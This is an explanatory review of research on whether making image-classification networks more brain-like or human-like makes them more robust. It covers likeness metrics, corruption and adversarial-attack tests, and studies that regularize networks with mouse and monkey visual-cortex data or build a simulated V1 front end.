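# Does making AI models more human-like or brain-like make them more robust?

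## What brain likeness and robustness mean, and how each is measured

An artificial neural network is a program that passes an input, such as a photograph, through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units until the network does a task well, such as naming the object in the photograph. Networks that do the task about equally well can still differ inside. Researchers call a network more brain-like or more human-like if the activity of its units better predicts recordings from a monkey's or a person's brain, or if it makes the same mistakes as people or groups pictures as they would. Robustness is how well a network keeps working when its inputs change, whether because an attacker altered them, the camera was out of focus, or the network is used in a setting its training did not cover.

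Several research groups have proposed that brain likeness and robustness go together. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) says that aligning networks with human vision "promises to increase their robustness and generalization abilities". If so, a likeness score (any number for how brain-like or human-like a network is) could give some indication of how a network will behave in untested conditions. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018), however, introduced a widely used collection of likeness tests for vision networks but did not claim that it would automatically lead to better models for machine learning.

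### The ventral stream

Most of this research compares networks with the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition in monkeys and people. Signals from the eye reach the primary visual cortex (V1), then pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons further along this path respond to more complex features. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (2026) summarizes the usual account, in which neurons in V1 respond to edges at a particular angle, some neurons in V4 to the curvature of an object's outline, and some in IT to more complex shapes.

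*How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) uses the term "core recognition" for identifying an object at a glance, with no hint about what or where it will be. Monkeys can respond about 250 milliseconds after an image appears and people after about 350, which leaves less than 200 milliseconds for visual processing. Recognition is difficult because an object almost never produces the same image twice. A car can appear anywhere in view, at any distance and angle, in any light and against any background. Damage to the later part of the ventral stream, especially the inferior temporal cortex (IT), can leave an animal able to see but poor at telling complex objects apart.

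Their account of how the brain copes is geometric. If you record a hundred neurons while an animal looks at a picture, the strengths of their responses define a point in a hundred-dimensional space. As the car turns or comes closer, the point moves and traces out a surface. At the early stages, the surfaces of different objects are tangled together, like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. By IT they are flatter and further apart, so a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, followed by a threshold, is enough to separate cars from everything else. The last layer of an image-classification network does much the same thing when it takes weighted sums of the activations (unit outputs) before it, so it is natural to compare the network with the brain.

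### Ways of scoring likeness

Neural predictivity is how well a network's activations predict brain responses to new images. The data that Schrimpf and colleagues used came from two macaques, which looked at 2,560 grayscale pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, about 50 times in all, while electrodes recorded 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. The researchers then ran the same pictures through a network and fitted a linear map from the activations of one layer to each recording site:

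$$y = Xw + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the site's response to each picture, *X* holds the network's activations, *w* is a set of fitted weights and *ε* is noise. The weights are fitted on some of the pictures, and the site's score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses on the rest. A brain area's score is the median over all its sites. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, fit on 90% of the pictures, test on the remaining 10% and repeat this ten times. A fitted map is needed because no unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron, but being able to reweight so many activations has raised doubts about what a high score means.

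A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model could not predict it exactly. The noise ceiling is the best score that the data allow. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated it by splitting the repeated showings in half and correlating the responses in the two halves, with a correction for the smaller amount of data in each. Later versions of Brain-Score divide the raw score by the ceiling. In an example on Brain-Score's *Benchmarks* page, a raw score of 0.8 with a ceiling of 0.8 becomes 1. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a different standard, under which a model passes if it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. The two standards can give different results because a neuron may respond very reliably in one animal but have no close counterpart in another.

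Representational similarity compares which inputs two systems treat as alike, without fitting a map between them. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard analysis. Researchers tabulate how different the brain's responses are for every pair of pictures, make the same table from a network's activations, and correlate the two. They then compare networks by how well each one's table predicts the brain's. The noise ceiling for this analysis is a band with a lower and an upper bound. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) uses a closely related measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), to compare language models with brain scans. CKA is 1 when two systems arrange the same items identically relative to one another.

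Behavioral alignment leaves the brain aside and compares choices. For their error-pattern test, Schrimpf and colleagues drew on data from 1,472 people recruited online, who saw a picture for 100 milliseconds and then picked which of two objects had been in it. The answers fill a table of 240 pictures by 24 objects, which records how hard each picture is against each alternative. For the network, the researchers train a simple classifier on its activations and compute matching entries. If the picture shows a dog and the alternative is a bear, the entry is *p*(dog) / (*p*(dog) + *p*(bear)). After removing response biases and the average difficulty of each pair of objects, they correlate the two tables and correct for noise:

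$$r = \frac{r_{st}}{\sqrt{r_{ss}\, r_{tt}}}$$

where *r*ₛₜ is the correlation between network and people, and *r*ₛₛ and *r*ₜₜ are the reliabilities of the network's and the people's own data. A network that names every picture correctly cannot get full marks on this test, because people do not name every picture correctly. Error consistency is a simpler measure in the same spirit, of whether people and networks go wrong on the same images. Shape bias uses pictures in which two cues conflict, say the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and counts how often the decision follows the shape.

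In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the others. Much of the data comes from THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts and 26,107 images described in *THINGS-data* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023). *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) draws on 4.7 million such judgments from 12,340 people. To get a network's answer, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar activations and take the third as the odd one out. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) puts the highest achievable score at about 67%, because people often disagree with each other. A network that agrees with people on 60% of triplets is therefore only about 7 percentage points below the best possible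 score.

Brain-Score gathers many of these tests in one public platform. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) define a benchmark as experimental data, the steps for rerunning the experiment on a model, and a fixed way of comparing the results. Anyone who submits a network must also commit to which layer represents each brain area. The 2018 version averaged three scores, for V4, IT and behavior. The platform later added V1 and V2, using recordings of about a hundred neurons in each area while monkeys viewed 315 texture images, and by 2025 it offered 106 benchmarks. Some of these are engineering tests, such as accuracy, which do not count toward the overall score. Averaging hides much of the disagreement between the measures. Ahlert and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.198 between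 them, so two studies of "brain-like" networks may be about rather different networks.

### Robustness without an adversary

Common corruptions are everyday kinds of image damage, such as sensor noise, blur, fog, poor contrast and heavy compression. A test applies them at several strengths and records how far accuracy falls. The corruptions are not designed to fool a particular network, so the test measures robustness under typical conditions and gives little information about the worst case.

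Distribution shift is broader and includes clean images that differ from the training data. For example, a network trained on photographs may be tested on sketches, or one trained on scans from one hospital may be tested on scans from another hospital's machine. Learning from few examples is a related ability. To measure it, researchers show the network one or five labeled pictures of a new category and test how well it recognizes other pictures from that category. People are good at this, so some researchers expect human-like networks to be good at it too.

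Some of a network's errors are also more serious than others. Most classifiers report a confidence with each answer, and a wrong answer is less serious if its confidence is low, because a person or another program can catch it. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. To check this, testers group the answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its share of correct answers. Even a perfectly calibrated network's confidence can be useless for finding its errors, for example if the network is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every answer.

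### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack looks for the worst input within a set distance of the original. Let *f* be the network, *x* an image, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker wants the change *δ* that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The limit *ε* sets the maximum size of the attack, and the subscript *p* sets how to measure that size. Under ℓ∞, the most common choice, no pixel value may change by more than *ε*. Under ℓ2, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest change very little. Attack sizes are often written as fractions such as 1/255 or 8/255 because digital images usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly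 under attack, means little without *ε*, because a network that gets most images right at 1/255 may get most of them wrong at 8/255.

Nobody can solve the maximization exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the image or a random point near it and computes the gradient, which gives the direction of pixel changes that raises the loss fastest. It then takes a small step that way. If the step leaves the permitted region, the method moves the image back to the nearest permitted point, and the process repeats. In symbols,

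$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\, \nabla L(x^{(k)})\big)$$

with step size *η* and *P* for the move back. Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop: at each round the attack finds harmful versions of the training images, and the network learns to classify those correctly.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because an attack only approximates the worst case. The gap between the two can be very large when a network has gradient masking, meaning that its gradients give an attacker no useful direction even though harmful inputs lie close by. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trace the problem to operations that have no proper gradient, randomness inside the network, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. They found that seven of nine defenses accepted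 at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on masking, and they broke six of those completely and one partly.

They also list signs that something is wrong with a test: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, an attack without gradients beats one with them, random guessing finds errors that the gradient search missed, a larger *ε* does not help the attacker, or an attack with no limit still fails on some images. A defense can pass these checks and still depend on masking, as *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed with a counterexample. The paper focused on defenses that add random noise inside the network, where masking is often the main source of the apparent robustness.

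PGD can also fail for more mundane reasons. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) point out that multiplying a network's outputs by a large constant changes none of its decisions but can shrink the gradient of the usual loss until the computer rounds it to zero. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses a loss that this rescaling does not affect. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the network's decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, and in all but two cases they got lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. AutoAttack is still commonly used,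 for instance in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum, because a defense that does well against it can still fail against an attack designed for that defense. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The defense combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. Attacks on it produced changes that looked meaningful to people, as attacks on truly robust networks often do. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the defense kept 62% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but only 11% under an attack built specifically for it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that arguments from human vision can help build intuition but are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness". Judging how robust a brain-inspired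 network is therefore depends as much on which attack was used as on the accuracy reported.

### Why a link seemed likely

The case for a link between human likeness and robustness starts with the observation that image changes people can hardly see cause networks to fail but don't affect human perception (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*). The human visual system must therefore represent the original and altered images in nearly the same way. A network that represented images as people do would too, and so would give both images the same label. The same reasoning extends to blur, noise and unfamiliar settings, which people also handle well.

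The argument is sound if the match holds for every image, including altered ones. Likeness scores do not establish this, because they usually come from a few hundred or a few thousand ordinary pictures, while an attack searches among inputs the monkeys were never shown. A linear map can also ignore activations that resemble nothing in the brain. If a network has these alongside brain-like ones, the map can give them a weight of zero, so they need not lower the score. The network's own classifier may still depend on them, and an attacker can exploit them. Experiments must therefore test whether a higher score brings more robustness in practice.

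### Four claims and the experiments they need

The weakest claim is that likeness and robustness are positively correlated across networks. A survey can test this by scoring many networks on both. The main risk is treating related networks as independent observations, since public collections contain families of networks with the same design or training data. In an example Rahbar gives from work on language, an effect had *p* = 0.0006 across 272 pairs of languages, but *p* = 0.155 when the unit of analysis was the seventeen languages.

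To show that likeness causes robustness, researchers have to raise the likeness of a network and see what happens. Neural regularization is the most direct way. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss,

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{align}}$$

where *L*_align grows as the network's representations depart from recorded brain responses, and *λ* sets how much this counts. Suppose that the network then resists attacks better than one without the penalty. The brain data may still have had nothing to do with it, because almost any extra penalty restrains training, and restraint can help by itself.

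Two controls test whether a gain comes from the brain data itself, and Rahbar uses both. Shuffled brain data are real recordings assigned to the wrong inputs, so they keep the statistics of brain activity but carry no information about the particular picture or sentence. Random targets are noise with the same number of dimensions, which puts the same kind of constraint on the network without using brain data. Rahbar attributes a gain to the brain data only if the real recordings beat both controls. A further check is whether training made the network more brain-like, ideally measured on inputs outside the training set. If it didn't, the experiment can't show what effect brain likeness has.

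Even a gain that passes these controls may not depend on brain data. Real recordings contain information about which pictures show similar things, and shuffling destroys that information along with everything else. Category labels or another network's activations could supply some of it. A stricter control therefore uses a target that contains no brain data but is just as informative about the pictures. Without this control, an experiment can show that the recordings contained something useful, but not that it was specific to brains.

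Robustness may instead cause likeness. To test this, researchers can train copies of one model design on the same images, some normally and others adversarially, and compare their likeness scores. Training further copies with random noise of the same size as the attacks would show whether any difference depends on the attacks or whether random noise also produces it. The comparison should also account for accuracy on unaltered images, because adversarial training tends to lower it and it can affect likeness scores by itself.

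Alternatively, brain likeness and robustness may share a cause, such as larger training sets or a reliance on coarse shapes over fine detail. An attacker can easily alter fine detail without anyone noticing, and people may use it less than networks do. Researchers surveying existing networks can look for a shared cause by comparing only networks that are equal in the suspected property and checking whether the correlation disappears. Changing the property directly gives more convincing evidence, for example by blurring some of the training pictures while using no brain data or attacks in training. If likeness and robustness then rise together, engineers could make networks more robust in this way without brain recordings.

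## Training image classifiers to match mouse visual cortex

The first large test of neural regularization used recordings from mice. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), Li, Brendel and colleagues trained image classifiers both to name the object in a picture and to treat two pictures as alike when the primary visual cortex (V1) of a mouse responds to them alike. Their networks kept far more accuracy on noisy images than ordinary networks did, and resisted adversarial attacks slightly better. Five years later, another group got similar gains without brain data, using a target computed from the pictures' pixels.

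### From recordings to a table of similarities

Li and colleagues chose mice because genetic tools make it possible to record about 8,000 of their neurons at once. Each mouse had its head fixed in place but could run on a treadmill while it watched grayscale photographs for half a second each. In a session, it saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times each.

The repeated photographs show how reliable each neuron is. The researchers gave a neuron a high weight if its average response differed a lot between photographs and varied little between showings of the same one, so erratic neurons counted for little. For each photograph, they then subtracted the average response of the whole population and scaled the result to length one. This gives a vector *e* for every photograph, and the similarity of photographs *i* and *j* is

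$$S_{ij} = e_i \cdot e_j$$

The value is 1 if the two response patterns are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

For the 100 repeated photographs, averaging over showings removed much of the noise, and the resulting tables of similarities looked much the same across mice and days. Similarities from single showings were far less reliable and correlated with the averaged ones at only 0.39. Because the mice saw the other 5,000 photographs only once, Li and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph, the mouse's running speed, and the position and size of its pupil. Similarities computed from these predictions correlated with the averaged ones at 0.73. The classifier was then trained to match the predicted similarities for the 5,000 photographs, averaged over eight recording sessions, rather than measured ones.

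### One pair of photographs through the loss

The training loss has the form described earlier, with this penalty for each pair of photographs:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{neural}}_{ij})\big]^2$$

*S*^neural is the entry for a pair of photographs in the mouse-based table, and *S*^CNN is the similarity of the classifier's own activations for the same two photographs. The classifier was ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, trained to sort grayscale CIFAR-10 images into ten categories. Each training step used a batch of labeled CIFAR-10 images for the first term and a batch of photograph pairs from the mouse experiment for the second.

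If two photographs have a similarity of 0.6 in the mouse-based table but 0.2 in the classifier, arctanh turns these values into 0.69 and 0.20. The squared gap is 0.24, and with the weight *α* = 20 that Li and colleagues used, the pair adds 4.8 to the loss. This is large compared with the task loss of a network that guesses evenly among ten categories, which is about 2.3. Training therefore adjusts the network's connections to make its activations for the two photographs more alike. Once their similarity reaches 0.55, the pair adds only 0.11. Because arctanh stretches the ends of the scale, a gap between 0.6 and 0.9 adds about six times as much to the loss as a gap between 0 and 0.3.

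No layer of the network obviously corresponds to V1, so the researchers computed *S*^CNN at five layers and averaged the results using learned weights. Nearly all the weight usually ended up on a single early layer. The network also processes the CIFAR-10 images through the same connections, so a penalty on one set of pictures can change how it classifies another.

### Gains against noise and attacks

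At the highest level of random pixel noise, the ordinary network got about 20% of the test images right and the mouse-regularized network about 50%. The mouse-regularized network was slightly less accurate on clean images. A deeper network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, showed the same pattern.

Li and colleagues ran two controls. One shuffled the table, so the similarities no longer matched the right photographs. The other replaced it with similarities from a layer of VGG19, a network already trained on many photographs. Earlier work had found this layer to be the most similar to V1, so it supplied rich information about the pictures without any recordings. Both controls improved robustness to noise, but less than the mouse-based target did.

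To measure robustness to adversarial attacks, they searched for the smallest change to each of 1,000 test images that would alter the network's answer, and reported the median size of those changes. A larger median means a more robust network.

| Training | Median change needed (ℓ∞) | Median change needed (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Similarities from VGG19 | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
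| Shuffled mouse-based similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse-based similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 | not given |

Under ℓ∞, the mouse-based target raised the median change needed to fool the network by 0.0009, and the shuffled one raised it by 0.0005. So more than half of the gain came from a penalty that carried no usable information about how the mouse saw any particular photograph. Under ℓ2, the share was about half. The effect was also small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in a digital image is about 0.0039, so a change of less than one step per pixel was enough to fool even the mouse-regularized network on the median image. Adversarial training gained about thirty times as much, but Li and colleagues point out that it takes a lot of computation and protects less well against kinds of change it did not train on.

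They doubt that gradient masking explains their result, because attacks that alter as few pixels as possible worked equally well on all their networks. They also tried many settings for each attack and kept the most damaging.

When Li and colleagues used the raw recordings in place of the predicted responses, they did not get a comparable boost against noise. They think single responses are too variable, which fits the low correlation of 0.39. They did not test this version against attacks. The predictive network may also have contributed to the original boost. It was small and heavily regularized, so it probably gave similar outputs for similar-looking pictures regardless of how the neurons responded. Li and colleagues suggest that the shuffled table can stand in for a badly trained predictive network. It is a poor substitute, because even a bad network would usually give nearly identical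 responses to two nearly identical pictures, and a shuffled table does not. A better control would be a predictive network of the same design trained on shuffled responses.

Li and colleagues said they did not know which aspects of the neural representation made the method work, and called this the most important question.

### A target made from pixels

In *A Brain-Inspired Regularizer for Adversarial Robustness*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) looked for the answer in the target itself. They treated each photograph as a list of brightness values, subtracted the mean, scaled the list to length one and computed similarities as before. These pixel similarities correlated strongly with the V1-based ones, so much of the information in the table was available from the photographs alone.

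Replacing the V1-based target with plain pixel similarity produced only part of the benefit, so the V1-based target added something beyond pixel similarity. Pixel similarity gave modest protection against random noise and against the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and shrinks the alteration while the network still gives a wrong answer. It gave no clear protection against changes designed to fool a different network.

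When Attias and colleagues compared the two tables, they saw the same pattern in both, but with more contrast in the V1-based one. They imitated this with a threshold:

$$S^{Th}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij} > Th \\ -1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij} < -Th \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments *Th* was 0.8, so a pair with pixel similarity 0.85 has a target of almost exactly 1, and a pair with similarity 0.5 has a target of 0. The network learns to give nearly identical activations to pictures with similar pixels, as if one were an attacked version of the other, and unrelated activations to most other pairs.

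This target worked as well as the neural regularizer against random noise, the Boundary Attack and image changes designed to fool another network. It also worked when the pairs came from CIFAR-10 itself, and as few as 100 pictures gave some protection. The researchers got the idea for the threshold from V1 data, but applying it doesn't require recording from an animal.

Attias and colleagues used only black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query the network but cannot see its gradients, so their result does not show that the two regularizers are equally good against the gradient-based attacks that Li and colleagues used. They also acknowledge that their regularizer works less well against some black-box attacks and some common corruptions. In addition, they had an extra setting to tune, the threshold, and chose its value partly by how much robustness it produced. Still, the pixel target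 provides the stricter control described earlier, which the shuffled table could not.

### Joint training on monkey V1

Mice have coarse vision, so recordings from monkeys might help more. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) used the responses of 458 V1 neurons in two macaques to about 24,000 photographs. They trained a network on two tasks that shared its early layers: classifying small grayscale images into 200 categories, and predicting the neurons' responses rather than matching similarities. As in the mouse study, they first fitted a predictive network to the recordings and used its output as the target for all 100,000 training images.

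They tested the trained networks on 14 common image corruptions that were not used in training. A network's robustness score is its accuracy on each corruption divided by an ordinary network's, averaged across corruptions, so the ordinary network scores 100%. Networks jointly trained on predicted responses scored 118%, compared with 109% for the real responses and 98% for shuffled ones, so the real responses did help on this test.

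Accuracy rose on 9 of the 14 corruptions, mainly those involving noise, blur and digital damage such as compression, but not on weather effects such as fog and snow. Accuracy on clean images fell from 49.3% to 46.3%, and to 44.7% in the network trained with shuffled responses. That network lost about 9% of its accuracy on clean images but only about 2% on corrupted ones, so the extra task alone may explain some of the reduced sensitivity to image damage.

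Safarani and colleagues also varied the balance between the two tasks. Networks that predicted V1 better were more robust, even after the researchers adjusted for clean accuracy, and the slope of this relationship was about 200 times as steep with real data as with shuffled data. This is better evidence that brain data improves robustness than the mouse study provides, though the experiment still lacks a control like the pixel target.

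In another control, they trained a network on corrupted images, froze its early layers and fitted a readout from those layers to the V1 data. They then trained a new network on this readout's responses to clean images. The new network became nearly as robust as the first, although its own training included no corrupted images. A training target can therefore pass on robustness that an artificial network gained from training on corrupted images.

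### The spatial-frequency explanation

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp detail. Random pixel noise and many adversarial changes are largely high-frequency, so a network that relies on low frequencies should resist them better.

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, tested whether reliance on low frequencies explains the gains from both mouse and monkey data. They first repeated the adversarial tests with attacks that had to produce a specific wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer. The change needed for half of the attacks to succeed rose from 1.25/255 to 2.89/255 with mouse data, and from 1.84/255 to 2.46/255 with monkey data. Both networks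 improved most on high-frequency corruptions. Attias and colleagues later found that their pixel target also protects mainly against high-frequency changes.

A more direct test used hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another, such as a coarse dog and a finely detailed truck. The researchers varied the cutoff frequency between the two and recorded the cutoff at which the network was equally likely to name either picture. When this cutoff is lower, the network needs fewer low frequencies to favor the coarse picture. With mouse data, it fell from 0.528 to 0.371 of the highest frequency the image can hold, but with monkey data it fell only from 0.426 to 0.376.

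The difference between the species fits what physiologists know about their vision. At the image sizes used in these experiments, a typical mouse V1 neuron prefers patterns that repeat about 2.7 times across an image, and a typical monkey V1 neuron prefers about 16.3 repeats. Training a network to match mouse visual cortex therefore partly trains it to respond to images as if they were blurred.

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues then put a fixed blurring layer in front of an ordinary ResNet18. The resulting network was comparable in robustness to several purpose-built methods and classified clean CIFAR-10 images with about 90% accuracy. Too much blur made performance on corrupted images worse again. On the larger images of ImageNet, frequency preference explained differences between networks less well.

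Frequency also doesn't fully explain the monkey results. Safarani and colleagues reconstructed noisy pictures from the activations of their jointly trained network, then filtered the original noisy pictures to have exactly the same frequency content as the reconstructions. The filtered pictures kept more background noise and had weaker edges than the reconstructions, so the network was doing something that a simple frequency filter does not. It may have been giving more weight to the borders of the main object.

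In the newest test, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to match human brain scans. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* reports that the more robust of these networks relied more on very low spatial frequencies and on a middle band that people need for recognizing objects. The correlation with robustness was 0.87 for the low frequencies and 0.98 for the middle band. To test whether either preference caused the robustness, the researchers trained ordinary networks to rely on the same bands by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. Networks became less robust when trained to rely on the middle band and gained at most modest robustness from relying on low frequencies, even though the low-frequency training changed their frequency preferences far more than training on brain scans had.

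So robustness can correlate strongly with frequency preference even when that preference contributes little to it. Shao and colleagues also caution that a blurring layer changes the gradients available to an attacker, which makes the success of blurred networks harder to interpret. But their experiments used human scans and larger color images, so it remains unclear how much frequency preference explains the mouse results, where the shift was large and the images were tiny.

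### Smoothness with and without a brain

A network is smooth if small changes to a picture cause only small changes in its activations and its loss. The link with robustness follows from a little calculus. For a small change *δ*,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)\cdot\delta$$

Under an ℓ∞ limit of *ε*, an attacker can raise the loss by at most about *ε* times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Shrinking the gradient by any method therefore limits small attacks. The thresholded pixel target encourages smoothness by giving near-identical pictures near-identical activations, and blurring does so for fine detail in particular. The mouse study is good evidence that such a constraint helps, but weak evidence that it has to come from a brain, because a rule about pixels did about as well in the tests that compared them.

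*On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol et al., 2020) tested a more abstract property of mouse V1. Earlier recordings from about 10,000 neurons had measured how the population's responses vary from picture to picture. When the independent patterns of variation are sorted from largest to smallest, the variance of the *n*th is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. In theory, if the variance declined much more slowly, fine details would affect the responses so strongly that tiny changes to a picture could change them abruptly. If it declined faster, the responses would capture less detail.

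Nassar and colleagues added a penalty that pushed a network's activations toward this 1/*n* pattern, without using neural recordings. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, these networks resisted both one-step and many-step gradient attacks better than ordinary ones. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, the penalty had to be applied to all three, because applying it only to the last had no effect on robustness.

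They compared this with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which directly encourages smoothness. The gradient penalty protected better against attacks, and the networks trained with it did not follow the 1/*n* pattern. The best pattern also depends on the task. In *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022), variance fell in proportion to 1/*n* raised to an adjustable power. Networks were most robust on MNIST when the power was around 1, as in the mouse, but on CIFAR-10 they were most robust when it was around 2 to 3.

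## Building a model of primary visual cortex into the first layers

Researchers can build a model of primary visual cortex (V1) into a network instead of training the network to match V1 recordings. Dapello, Marques and colleagues did this in 2020 with VOneNets, image classifiers whose first stage is a fixed simulation of monkey V1. They had noticed that ordinary networks were harder to attack if one of their layers matched V1 well. In later experiments, the simulated V1 helped a little with common image corruptions and more with adversarial attacks that make very small changes to an image. However, the protection against attacks depends on random noise, which also makes the attacks difficult to run properly.

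### From filters to noise

A VOneNet is a standard network, such as the 50-layer ResNet50, with its first few operations replaced by a unit called the VOneBlock. The block begins with a bank of Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes that fade out toward the edges:

$$G(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x+\varphi)$$

Here *x* runs across the stripes and *y* along them, *f* is the spatial frequency, *σ*ₓ and *σ*ᵧ set the size of the patch, and *φ* shifts the stripes sideways. A filter responds strongly where the image has edges or stripes at its own angle and spacing, much as a V1 neuron does. In a VOneNet, the researchers draw each filter's angle, spatial frequency and size at random from the distributions that physiologists measured in monkey V1, and keep the filters fixed during training, whereas an ordinary network learns its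 filters.

Half of the block's 512 channels imitate simple cells and half imitate complex cells, two types of V1 neuron. A simple cell responds to a stripe only in the right position, so its channel keeps positive filter outputs and sets negative ones to zero. A complex cell responds wherever the stripe falls within its patch of the image, so its channel takes the square root of the sum of the squared outputs of two filters. The two filters' stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, which keeps the result nearly constant when the stripe in the image shifts.

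The last step adds noise to imitate how a V1 neuron's responses vary between showings of the same picture. The variance of the neuron's spike count is about equal to its mean. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, give the formula that turns an activation *z* into a noisy one:

$$\tilde z = z + \frac{\mathcal{N}(0,\; a z + b)}{a}, \qquad a = 0.35,\; b = 0.07$$

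Here 𝒩(0, *v*) is a random number with mean 0 and variance *v*, and *az* + *b* is the expected number of spikes from a real neuron in 25 milliseconds. An activation of 2 corresponds to 0.77 spikes with a standard deviation of 0.88, so the noise is larger than the signal. The network draws new noise every time it processes an image, during and after training. A trainable layer then compresses the 512 channels to 64 and passes them to the rest of ResNet50, which learns to classify images in the usual way.

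### The original claim and its two parts

Dapello, Marques and colleagues tested VOneNets on a combined benchmark of common corruptions and white-box attacks, in which the attacker can use the network's gradients. They reported that VOneNets scored 18% higher than the ordinary networks they were based on and 3% higher than the best existing methods.

A combined score hides how different the two kinds of result are. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) trained a slightly modified VOneNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They reported the two kinds of result separately.

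| Test | ResNet50 accuracy | VOneNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.4% | 72.9% |
| All corruptions, average | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| Noise | 29.2% | 35.9% |
| Blur | 34.6% | 34.8% |
| Weather | 36.1% | 32.6% |
| Digital damage | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| PGD attack, ℓ∞ 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% |
| PGD attack, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% |
| PGD attack, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The VOneNet gained only 1.6 percentage points on average on corruptions, and it did worse than ResNet50 on weather effects. Gradient masking cannot inflate this result because a corruption test does not use gradients. The gains against attacks were much larger, but they almost disappeared at a perturbation size of 4/255. Most of the improvement in a combined score therefore comes from the smallest attacks.

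### Whether the filters have to match V1

Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, tested whether the monkey data matter for robustness to corruptions. They built two VOneNets without noise and trained them on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories of small images. They drew the first network's filter settings from the V1 distributions, including the relationship between a filter's size and its spatial frequency. For the second, they drew each setting independently and uniformly from the same range.

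Accuracy averaged over 15 corruptions was 23.9% with the biological filters, 21.8% with the uniform ones and 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet18. The front end's small benefit over the ordinary ResNet18 therefore depended on matching its filters to V1. The biological filters also did better than the uniform ones on every corruption and on clean images.

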